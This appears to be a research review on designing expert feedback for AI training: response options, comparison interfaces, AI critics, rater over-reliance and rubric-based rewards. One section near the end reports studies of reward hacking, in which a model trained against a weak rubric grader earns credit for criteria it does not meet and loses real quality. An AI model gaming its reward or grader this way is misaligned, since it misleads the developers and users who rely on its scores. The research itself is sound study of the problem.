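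None of these studies compared forced choices with optional ties among the same raters. For experts, it seems wise to offer separate buttons for "equally good", "both unacceptable" and "I can't judge this". The last button matters most, because an expert outside her own speciality may otherwise guess. In the driving game, the untrained group chose "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, and the group trained in partial return chose it for only 3. Frequent "can't tell" answers may therefore also mean that raters don't know what standard to apply.

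### How strongly do they prefer it?

Asking for the strength of a preference yields more information than asking for a winner. Wang and colleagues put it to use by multiplying the ordinary loss by the strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −m × ln P(preferred response beats rejected response)

One "much better" then counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. This weighting raised the score on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better response, from 91.5 to 92.7. Another method, which required a larger gap between the two responses' rewards when the preference was stronger, left it at 91.5. The gain is small, and it depends on raters meaning the same thing by "much better".

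Annotators from different vendors may use the same scale differently. In the 2025 dataset, verdicts from Scale AI's annotators clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while verdicts from Translated's annotators clustered around zero. Annotators could not choose zero, so an overall zero means that they disagreed about which response was better, usually by a slight margin each way. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, may have been easier and produced responses of more similar quality.

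Neither the vendor nor the source of the prompts fully explains the difference in how strong the verdicts were. Scale AI's annotators had also labelled the 2024 dataset, and their verdicts there clustered around zero, which rules out a fixed habit at the vendor. The 2025 code prompts came from ShareGPT too, but the verdicts on them were strong. Changes in the guidelines, the responses or the subject could all have contributed.

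The cause matters because training weights each preference by its stated strength. If one firm's lawyers say "better" where another's say "slightly better", the first firm's preferences count double. Before pooling their labels, a developer should have both groups judge a few hundred of the same pairs. Without that overlap, adjusting the two groups to the same average strength could erase a real difference between the sets of responses they judged.

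### One verdict or several?

Separate questions helped to explain the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend them whenever a response has both strengths and weaknesses. They don't necessarily produce a better reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained one model on five separate qualities and another on helpfulness alone, the five-quality model scored slightly lower on RewardBench, at 92.4 compared with 93.0. For general conversation, an overall judgement seems to have captured most of what mattered. The separate scores are still useful for finding out why two experts disagree. (Full lists of criteria, or rubrics, are a different form of feedback and raise questions of their own.)

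The instructions also affect what raters notice. Wang and colleagues asked code annotators to check whether programs had enough explanatory comments, and 38% of the annotators' written reasons mentioned length or detail, compared with 31% in the general subset. The code responses were also longer, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

Length and formatting need particular care because raters notice them immediately, while an error may take an hour to find. Under the Nvidia guidelines, annotators were to put correctness ahead of clarity and ignore length unless two responses were otherwise tied. But they could also choose "much better" for a major difference in readability and formatting, just as they could for a major mistake. That would be a poor rule in medicine, where a wrong dose matters more than a neat table. Experts could rate substance and presentation separately,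 so that good presentation doesn't offset an error.

None of these studies held the content fixed while changing its length or layout. A developer could easily do this by showing experts two versions of the same legal advice, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and bullet points. Any consistent preference would be about presentation. The layout of the screen also matters for very long documents, and some tools break an answer into smaller parts for comparison.

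### What the rater knows

An expert who knows which company's model wrote an answer may judge the company's reputation along with the text. None of these studies measured this effect. Hiding the names takes almost no effort, and the GDPval graders and the judges of literary prose worked without them. Regular raters may still learn to recognise a model by its style. Asking them to guess the model after they give a verdict would show how often they can.

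The purpose of the work is harder to hide, and hiding it from paid professionals would usually be wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they approved of.

A doctor might have good reasons to want a model to give different advice than she would. She may be happy to recommend rest and a painkiller to a patient with a headache, because she has examined him and can see him again tomorrow. A chatbot can do neither, so she may want it to send the same patient to a clinic. In this case, "Which answer would you give?" and "Which answer should the model give?" have different correct answers. If the screen asks only "Which is better?", some doctors will answer the first question and some the second, and the developer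 will record the difference as a disagreement about medicine.

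## Can an interface help experts compare long, technical work?

Clear questions and fair response options help little if an expert loses track of what she is comparing. She can keep two short paragraphs in mind at once, but not two forty-page opinions on a merger. Researchers have built several kinds of tools to help, including programs that split a text into individual claims and AI critics that point out suspected mistakes. The gains so far are modest, and most were measured with lay raters, students or contractors. None of the studies below had senior professionals compare two long documents from their own field.

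### Where a long comparison goes wrong

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into steps. A rater has to understand the request, read both answers, find the parts that correspond, judge each difference and combine those judgements into one verdict. In professional work, the rater also has to check the facts, often against other documents.

An expert can make mistakes at every step of comparing two long documents. Suppose a tax lawyer is comparing two twenty-page memos on whether a client can deduct the cost of moving a factory. She may skim the request and miss that the move has already happened. By page 15 of the second memo, she may have forgotten how the first one dealt with the lease. The memos cover their points in different orders, so she may not notice that only one mentions a filing deadline. Both cite a court ruling, and she may trust the citation because finding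 and reading the ruling would take half an hour. At the end she must weigh one serious mistake against a dozen small merits, with the second memo fresher in her mind than the first.

Small risks of error add up over six steps. If the expert has a 95% chance of completing each step without a mistake that changes her verdict, and the mistakes are independent, she has a 74% chance of completing all six without one (0.95⁶). A perfect aid for one step would raise that to 77%, so an interface that only helps her match up passages will have a small effect, even if it does that perfectly.

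### Splitting answers into claims

DxHF is an interface for the reading and matching steps. GPT-4 splits each sentence of both answers into claims with one piece of information each, keeping the original words where possible. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them. A second model scores each claim's relevance to the request from 0 to 1, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. It also draws lines between claims with similar meanings and labels each line with a keyword. Raters can still open the full text.

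Shi and colleagues tested DxHF on 160 people from the general public. Each person compared ten pairs of chatbot answers, five with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary display and 66.3% with DxHF, where guessing would give 50%. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain of their choices, the gain in accuracy was 6.4 percentage points.

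By the information formula used earlier, the improvement doubles the information in a label, from about 0.04 bits to 0.08. That would be worth the extra 18 seconds, since reading two answers takes much longer. But the study used only ten pairs of answers. The statistical test accounts for variation among participants but not among pairs, so another ten pairs might have given a different result.

A follow-up with 36 people compared the full interface with two reduced versions. Participants were right in 72 of 108 comparisons (66.7%) with the full version, 71 (65.7%) without the links and 68 (63.0%) without the relevance shading. Participants found the full version the most useful, but the differences in accuracy are too small to show that either feature helps.

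Experts have further reasons for caution. Shi and colleagues removed questions that needed professional knowledge, even "What is a logical fallacy?" They also counted a choice as correct if it matched an earlier crowdworker's label, so a pharmacist who caught a dangerous dose that the crowdworker had missed would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF is a poor fit for judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that a rater might never read the text as a whole.

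Splitting text into separate claims can also detach the qualifications that professional writing depends on. For example, a clause might require a supplier to indemnify a buyer up to a cap, except for losses caused by the buyer's own designs. A program might split this into three claims, and the first, read alone, would greatly overstate the supplier's obligation. The pale grey text is risky too, because a model scoring relevance to "How much should I take?" may give a low score to a warning about a drug interaction.

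Simply counting the claims would also be a mistake, because some matter more than others. A pharmacist, for example, would let one wrong dose outweigh twenty correct remarks. Shi and colleagues ran a simulation in which a language model scored claims in place of human raters. The benefit of splitting text into claims levelled off among the most consistent simulated raters, which they attribute to the simulation treating every claim equally. The DxHF interface itself lets raters decide how much each claim matters.

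DxHF's participants mostly praised it, but praise is weak evidence that a tool works. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six of Google's in-house annotators a new interface in which selecting a word highlighted it everywhere it appeared. All six called the highlighting useful, although one had never used it, according to the logs. Gooding and colleagues suspect that annotators may feel they have to praise their employer's tools.

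Average agreement in that pilot fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. This is weak evidence against highlighting, because the annotators had used the old interface for six months and the new one came with a harder task, ranking several summaries instead of choosing the best. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. To find out whether a tool works, a developer should change one thing at a time, log how experts use the tool and count how many planted errors they catch.

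### Rating sentence by sentence

DxHF users read claims separately but gave one overall verdict. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also had six physicians rate the parts separately. The study used 100 questions from real patients, each with three answers, written by a doctor, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. In one design, the physicians rated the whole answer. In the other, they saw the whole answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence, repeating this for up to six sentences per answer.

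The table shows how closely the physicians agreed. The sentence column has two figures because Bologna and colleagues calculated agreement on single sentences and again after combining the sentence ratings into one rating for the whole answer.

| Quality | Whole answer (kappa) | Sentence by sentence (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

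The effect depends on how much of an answer a physician must read to judge each quality. One patient asked whether Accutane, an acne drug, is like an antibiotic. A physician can check the claim that it isn't an antibiotic without reading the rest of the answer. Another patient asked what causes ringworm, and the doctor's answer ended with a sentence about antifungal treatment. One physician might call that sentence irrelevant and another useful background, even if both agreed that the answer as a whole addressed the question.

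Risks are even harder to judge, because highlighting can't reveal a missing warning. The rater has to think of what should have been there. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks.

Much of the rise in agreement on correctness could come from physicians approving almost everything when they saw one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing at random would pick every option equally often, so it doesn't correct for one verdict being much more common than the others. Averaged over the three sources, correctness scored about 0.88 out of 1 for whole answers and 0.97 for sentences. Two raters who approved 88% of answers at random would reach a kappa of about 0.67, and two who approved 97% would reach about 0.9. The physicians may have been right to approve so much, but we can't tell from the agreement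 figure.

Rating individual sentences also took nearly twice as long as rating the whole answer, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Bologna and colleagues calculated that rating three sentences would work almost as well as rating six and take about as long as rating the whole answer. Scores from random sets of three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six. However, the three sentences are among the six, so the correlation would be about 0.7 even if the ratings of sentences within an answer were unrelated.

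Checking a random sample of sentences is a reasonable way to estimate a model's average quality over hundreds of answers, but a bad way to label a single preference pair. If one of an answer's six sentences contains a dangerous dose, a physician who checks three at random will miss it half the time.

The two designs also ranked the sources differently. The doctors' answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 for correctness when physicians rated them whole and 0.99 when they rated each sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that longer, more elaborate answers seem more correct when rated whole. If so, whole-answer ratings would teach a reward model to favour length. But the physicians may also have marked the short answers down for leaving things out, which sentence ratings can't capture. Asking physicians separately whether anything important is missing would help distinguish these explanations.

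Sentence ratings didn't clearly make individual physicians more consistent, either. When physicians rated six answers again at the end of the study, they repeated 97% of their whole-answer verdicts on correctness but 86% of their sentence verdicts. On risks, they repeated 47% of their whole-answer verdicts and 67% of their sentence verdicts, but six answers are too few to establish which kind of rating is more consistent.

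Lay raters have shown a similar difference between tasks that divide well into subtasks and tasks that don't. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break questions into subtasks and send people the ones where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 10 on questions that required a web search, but it did not rise on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks captured what the conversation was about but not whether anyone was being deceptive. Each set contained at most about 30 questions, and GPT-5-mini put the final answers together, so the gains may not be due entirely to people.

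The evidence favours an interface in which a physician comparing two treatment plans checks the factual claims one at a time, judges the relevance of each plan as a whole, and looks separately for missing risks. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on preference pairs.

### AI critics and false alarms

Raters still have to find the mistakes in a text that has been split up, and an AI critic tries to point them out. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into such code and describe them, so the researchers could score critiques against known errors.

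CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Even so, many wrote short reviews, and some didn't know the library the code used. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time.

The critic also reported nonexistent and trivial bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real problems as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working unaided. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. OpenAI could adjust the length, but McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best training data, and they didn't train a model on labels from assisted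 raters to find out.

CriticGPT also commented on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave such answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

The comparison exaggerates the critic's effect. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had reported problems in half of the answers, 12% of all answers would have a confirmed problem. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because a confident critique persuaded them, and the researchers had no answer key to check this.

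### When raters trust the AI too much

A rater who accepts an AI's advice without checking it gains when the advice is right and loses when it is wrong. If the AI is right on a share q of the items, the overall effect is:

change in accuracy = q × change when the AI is right + (1 − q) × change when the AI is wrong

Suppose a critic raises an expert's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the critic is right and lowers it by 30 when the critic is wrong. If the critic is right 90% of the time, the expert's accuracy rises by 6 points overall. If the critic is right 60% of the time, it falls by 6. Developers mostly want experts for hard items, on which a critic is more likely to be wrong. A critic that helped in a trial on ordinary pairs could therefore make experts less accurate on the items they are hired to judge.

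Xu and colleagues provide measured values for this formula. They showed lay raters GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the model was least confident. The model alone was right on 37.7% of these. The raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second change was not statistically significant. The formula gives 0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3, or 9.9 points, which matches the raters' overall rise from 28.4% to 38.3%. They gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions and ended up barely more accurate than the model alone.

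The form of the help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had lay raters fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers kept its high-confidence verdicts and gave people the remaining 280 sentences. On those, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

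Jain and colleagues then tried ten versions of an assistant. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, but not when they saw only its search results and selected quotations. With this evidence-only version, the combination of AI and people reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the people worked unaided. If the whole difference came from the 280 sentences, accuracy on them rose to about 85%.

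As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that included the AI's opinion made them perform worse. The study doesn't show whether experts would follow the same pattern. They begin with more knowledge than these raters ever acquired, so they may gain less from the start. But they might also benefit from good evidence for longer, because a dispute over a treatment plan is much harder to look up than a sentence about a public fact.

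### Advice with the source attached

The evidence closest to expert work comes from law students. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) covers debt cases in which the defendant hadn't responded and the court had to check the creditor's papers. The files averaged about 55 pages. Sixty-six students trained for 80 minutes, then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. In half the reviews, they saw AI recommendations on each legal requirement. Every recommendation included a quotation or table from the file, and students could open the original page with the passage highlighted.

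Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They gained most where they had to search many pages for one fact. Confirming that a fact appears on a given page is much quicker than finding it. They made 62% fewer errors when judging whether sworn evidence supported the size of the debt, but did hardly any better when judging whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, which required looking in only a few places.

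Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Unaided students often rejected papers that were in order, and they did so less with the assistant. The evidence on missed faults is weaker because the test included only 11 cases with a defect serious enough to defeat the claim. Students caught eight of those unaided and nine with the assistant. They caught 13 of 19 defective addresses unaided and 12 with the assistant. Developers want experts above all to catch rare, serious faults, so these results matter most to them, but the sample is too small to rely on.

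Students caught most of the AI's mistakes, although they accepted a few on questions that unaided students had answered correctly. The task suited the tool unusually well because nearly every answer was on a page in the file that the tool could link to, unlike a judgement about whether a settlement is wise.

Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting directs readers to the original words, whereas a summary adds another text that they may have to check.

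AI advice can steer experienced reviewers too. In scientific peer review, experts judge long, technical documents. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small feasibility study in which a detailed AI critique was broad but also influenced which issues the human supervisors attended to. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls for studies of whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on, and warns that shared AI advice could make reviewers' opinions more alike.

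That last danger is easy to overlook because a shared critique can make each expert more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. In the earlier panel, three independent raters were each right on 80% of pairs, and their majority was right on 89.6%. Suppose a shared critique raises each rater's accuracy to 85% but leads all three to choose wrongly on the same 10% of pairs. Each is then right on about 94% of the remaining pairs. If their errors on those pairs are independent, their majority is right on 89.2% of all pairs. The experts would also agree more often, which would make the labels look better.

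A simple precaution is to have experts record a verdict before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who had to decide first relied less on AI advice. The developer should keep the verdicts from before and after the critique to measure how often it changes an expert's mind and, on pairs with known errors, whether the change was an improvement. Some of the critiques for those pairs should be deliberately wrong. On a panel of three experts, it may be better still to show the critique to only one.

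### Files, tools and missing context

Experts can check an answer only against material they have access to. The law students had the court file, CriticGPT's contractors could run the code and consult manuals, and DeepMind's raters could search the web. None of these studies tested how much these resources helped by removing them, so the argument for providing them rests mainly on what the work requires. For example, a reviewer without access to a client's accounts can judge whether a tax memo reads well, but can't check whether its figures are right.

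Research on feedback interfaces has paid more attention to how answers look than to source files or search. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces, three of them for text. It covers how each one selects, displays and links the model's outputs, but doesn't mention whether any of them includes source files or a search function. Shi suggests that future interfaces could use language models to summarise long outputs and mark possible problems. The results with law students favour marked passages over summaries, if each mark leads to the evidence.

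Experts should open the files in the programs they normally use, because if the screen shows only text, they will judge only the text. An accountant who sees a picture of a spreadsheet can't tell whether a total is a working formula or a number that the model typed in. In the spreadsheet itself, she can click on the cell, change an assumption and see whether the total changes. A lawyer comparing two edits of the same contract needs a tracked-changes view, which ordinary software can produce without AI judging what is relevant. An engineer may need to rotate a drawing or rerun a calculation.

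It is better to keep the request and the two answers in view, with everything else one click away. Hiding material to keep the screen tidy is dangerous when the decisive fact may be an old allergy on page 40 of the patient's record. A single search should cover the answers and the source files, so that a physician can find every mention of a drug in both treatment plans and the record.

The expert also needs a way to report missing information. An "I can't judge this" button should have a short field beside it where she can say what she would need, such as the patient's kidney function or the schedule to the contract, and whether her verdict would depend on it. Without these details, the developer won't know what to fix.

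Whether experts use the button will depend partly on how the developer treats those who do. CriticGPT's contractors could decline a task and did so 4% of the time, usually because the task was broken or not in English. DeepMind's raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions asked them to avoid it and the analysis counted it as a wrong answer, which made sense in a study of accuracy. In paid expert work, a developer should pay the same for a well-explained report of missing context as for a verdict, because experts who lose money by reporting a gap have a reason to guess.

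## Should experts compare, score, edit or write criteria?

An expert can choose between two answers, or can score each one, explain what is wrong with it, correct it, or list what any good answer should contain. Much of the research since 2025 is about these lists, called rubrics. A model can use a rubric to score thousands of new answers without going back to the expert, but it only rewards what the expert thought to write down.

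### One clause, five kinds of feedback

Suppose a company is buying payroll software and asks a model to draft the clause that limits the supplier's liability. Draft A is short and clear, and it caps what the supplier might owe at one year's fees. Draft B sets the same cap but exempts data breaches, which matters a great deal because the supplier will hold every employee's bank details. But B is wordy and misuses a defined term. The buyer's lawyer prefers B, although she wouldn't send out either draft as it stands.

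If she only compares the drafts, the developer learns that B won. The two drafts become a preference pair, and training raises B's score in the reward model. But the label doesn't include her reason. B is the longer draft, so the reward model could learn that longer clauses are better. Only other pairs in which a shorter clause wins can correct that. The label also doesn't show that both drafts need work.

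Scores would show that. She might give B a 6 out of 10 and A a 5, and the developer could train a reward model to predict those scores. But scores can mislead when lawyers share the work. A more lenient colleague who also prefers B might give it an 8 and A a 7. If the strict lawyer scores only B and the lenient one scores only A, A gets the higher score, 7 to 6, although both lawyers prefer B. Subtracting each lawyer's average score helps only if the lawyers have scored equally good drafts.

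The lawyer could add a written reason, such as "A caps the supplier's liability even if it leaks our bank details". The developer can then see which difference decided her choice and spot mistakes. If she had written that B has no cap, the developer would know that she had misread it. But an algorithm can't maximise a sentence, so the developer has to condense many reasons into criteria or train a model grader to give reasons before its verdict. Reasons are also often incomplete. The lawyer might have rejected B if its cap had been half as high, but she had no need to mention the cap because it was the same in both drafts.

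She could also edit B, replacing the misused term and cutting the text by half. The developer can then train the model to imitate a clause she would accept, as OpenAI did with answers that contractors wrote for InstructGPT. The developer can also treat the corrected and original versions as a preference pair. Two separately written drafts would differ in far more ways, most of them irrelevant. The corrected and original versions are identical up to her first change, and the model gives the shared words before it the same probability in both, so those words cancel out in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Training therefore acts on the change and the text after it.

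Edits have weaknesses too. A lawyer who corrects a serious error may also change "shall" to "must" out of habit, and comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which change mattered. She may polish a clause she should have deleted. And because the edited version is always marked as better, a reward model may learn to recognise an editor's habits instead of good law. It would help if she tagged each change as a correction, an improvement or a matter of style, and if a second lawyer then compared the two versions without knowing which was the original. None of the training experiments below used expert edits, so the case for edits rests on reasoning alone.

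Finally, she could write a rubric that describes what she wants from any draft, including those the model hasn't written yet. The other forms of feedback all describe particular drafts. The rubric still covers only this request, so she would need a different one if the client were the supplier.

### From a rubric to a reward

The lawyer gives each criterion a weight, with a negative weight for a fault to avoid. A model grader reads a draft and decides whether each criterion is met. The reward is usually a weighted score, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) defines in this way:

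score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

A result below zero counts as zero. The table applies a rubric to four drafts. Draft C is draft A plus a worked example of calculating the cap, and draft D is draft B plus a sentence that lets the supplier lower the cap later.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempts data breaches from the cap | 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
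| Sets the cap at a year's fees or more | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses defined terms correctly | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Stays under 100 words | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Includes a worked example | 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lets the supplier lower the cap | −4 | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Points out of 14** | | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| **Score** | | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

Many of the studies below train with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same request, and the algorithm compares each one with the rest of the group:

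advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

The four drafts average 7 points with a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are 0 for A, 0.53 for B, 1.07 for C and −1.60 for D. Training makes the model more likely to write drafts with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. It therefore pushes the model hardest towards C, even though C leaves the buyer exposed to the loss it fears most.

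The lawyer gave the exemption by far the largest weight, but C made up for missing it with points from easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this as a general weakness of weighted sums. One remedy is to group criteria that must be met together. If the cap and the exemption earn their 8 points only as a pair, B has 8 points, C has 6, and A and D have 4 each. But a draft with a sound cap and no exemption then earns no more than a draft with neither.

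A sum also hides which criteria an answer met. A clause that exempted data breaches and used the defined terms correctly, but got the cap wrong and ran too long, would get the same score as A, 7 points. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a method that treats the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence of an answer's quality. A small model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO, averaged over four test sets.

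Despite its faults, partial credit helps GRPO by making the answers in a group less likely to all get the same score. When they do, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If each answer has a 10% chance of passing and the reward is pass-or-fail, eight answers will all get the same result 43% of the time (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸). This happens most on the hardest requests, where the model most needs to improve.

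*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at the investment firm Vanguard to get this partial credit from a small amount of expert work. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the names and dates in the original question, and checked a model grader's scores against grades they had held back. They then trained a small model to rewrite queries, using a reward that combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of the search results.

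Scores varied within 44% of the groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, and the search results improved by up to 6% on the main measure. But the automatic part of the reward also gave partial credit, so this comparison doesn't isolate the experts' contribution. The training questions covered general knowledge rather than finance, so it's unclear how well the method would work on Vanguard's own documents.

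### Do rubrics train better models?

Rubrics have done well in training, but mostly against weak baselines. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that models trained on human-written rubrics beat models trained on a model judge's overall scores on every benchmark. This doesn't show whether rubrics would also beat a reward model trained on experts' choices. None of the studies in this section had the same experts both compare responses and write rubrics, then tested a model trained on their comparisons against one trained on their rubrics.

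Training with human-written rubrics also improved the starting model on every measure except one, a win rate that corrects for answer length. Some of the apparent improvement on the uncorrected win rate may therefore have come from longer answers.

The two forms can also work together. In the same study, adding criteria drawn from pairwise comparisons of answers during training improved the results further. A fixed rubric can't cover every habit that a model picks up as it learns, and comparing its newer answers with others may reveal what the rubric left out. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses preference pairs to train one model to write a rubric for each request and another to judge two answers with it. Both models earn a reward when the verdict matches the recorded preference. A developer who already has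 many recorded expert preferences could try this before asking anyone to write criteria, but the rubrics will miss anything that the experts consistently overlook.

Expert-written rubrics seem to work better than model-written ones, but the gap depends on what the model is given. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation*, human-written rubrics beat synthetic ones on 7 of 9 measures. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models on model-written rubrics and tested them on HealthBench. Rubrics worked better when the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer, and broad lists of criteria worked better than short lists of essentials. This suggests that experts could save time by writing or approving one good answer and leaving a model to turn it into criteria.

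The evidence that models can manage without experts is thinner. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the data supplier Handshake AI that writes rubrics without human labels. Scores from its rubrics matched scores from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best rival system's did. Training with its rubrics also gave results on HealthBench 4.5% better than training with a rival generator's, but that comparison didn't include experts. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics a model wrote without examples shared little wording with human ones, and a model judge rated the two only moderately similar. The judge's rating is the better evidence, because two rubrics can state the same requirement in different words.

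Even with good criteria, more training isn't always better. In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on 321 instruction-following requests and tested it on another 81. The requests had an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. On the test requests, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and answers became a third shorter, so rubric training doesn't always make a model wordier.

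### Meeting the criteria without doing good work

A model can earn a higher rubric score without improving, either because the grader makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak model grader and once with a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

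| Subject | Weak grader, start to end of training | Strong grader, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

The weak grader increasingly gave the model's answers points they didn't deserve. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often, and the model trained with it kept improving on HealthBench until the end.

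In about a third of the cases where graders wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. If the lawyer writes "caps liability at a year's fees and exempts data breaches" as one criterion, a careless grader may give draft A full credit for the cap alone. She should write two criteria, and the developer should group them when calculating the score if both must be met. Graders also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, and for passages on roughly the right topic.

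A better grader doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, but judges who saw no rubric still preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete than the original's but less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics probably explain much of this. All their weights were positive, so an extra correct point could raise the score, but an extra false statement didn't lower it unless it broke a listed criterion. This is a strong argument for penalties, like the one the lawyer applied to the sentence that let the supplier lower the cap.

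All the judges in this experiment were models, and judges without a rubric have their own biases, so the result doesn't show that human experts would have preferred the original model. A developer could test this by having experts compare answers from before and after training, without showing them the rubric. For checks during training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a stronger grader from another model family scores the same answers as the training grader every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores is a warning sign, though the stronger grader can't reveal a missing criterion if it uses the same rubric.

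High scores can also hide gaps when the model hasn't been trained on the rubric. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 615 questions from business school cases, with rubrics based on the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88% of the available credit but met every criterion on only 50% of the questions. The rubrics weighted all criteria equally, so the score doesn't show whether a model missed a minor detail or the main recommendation.

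### Do experts agree on the criteria?

Experts can agree almost perfectly when they apply a fixed list of factual criteria. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of professional work with drawings, charts and scans, three experts checked each of 50 pieces of AI work against a rubric and gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. On HealthBench, whose criteria require more judgement, physicians disagreed in over a fifth of cases.

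Singh and colleagues expected the experts to agree almost every time because their criteria specify the correct value, the acceptable margin or the required field. Two engineers will seldom disagree about whether a report gives a load as 40 kilonewtons if the rubric specifies that figure. The experts also judged only criteria with high weights, and the researchers removed some criteria that the work easily passed. The 99.8% figure therefore doesn't apply to criteria such as "gives sound advice".

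Agreement is much lower when experts write the criteria themselves. In the business study, three people trained in grading cases each wrote a rubric for the same ten questions before seeing any model's answers. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and those for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 items. This difference doesn't measure agreement on content, because rubrics of equal length may have nothing in common and a longer rubric may only list the same criteria in more detail.

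Three graders each used their own rubric to score the same answer to each of ten questions. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores (46.7%) were within 10 percentage points of each other, and one answer's scores ranged from 0% to 100%. All three graders had the instructor's solution, so experts without one might have differed even more. However, the sample is small, and the gaps may come partly from how strictly people applied their criteria.

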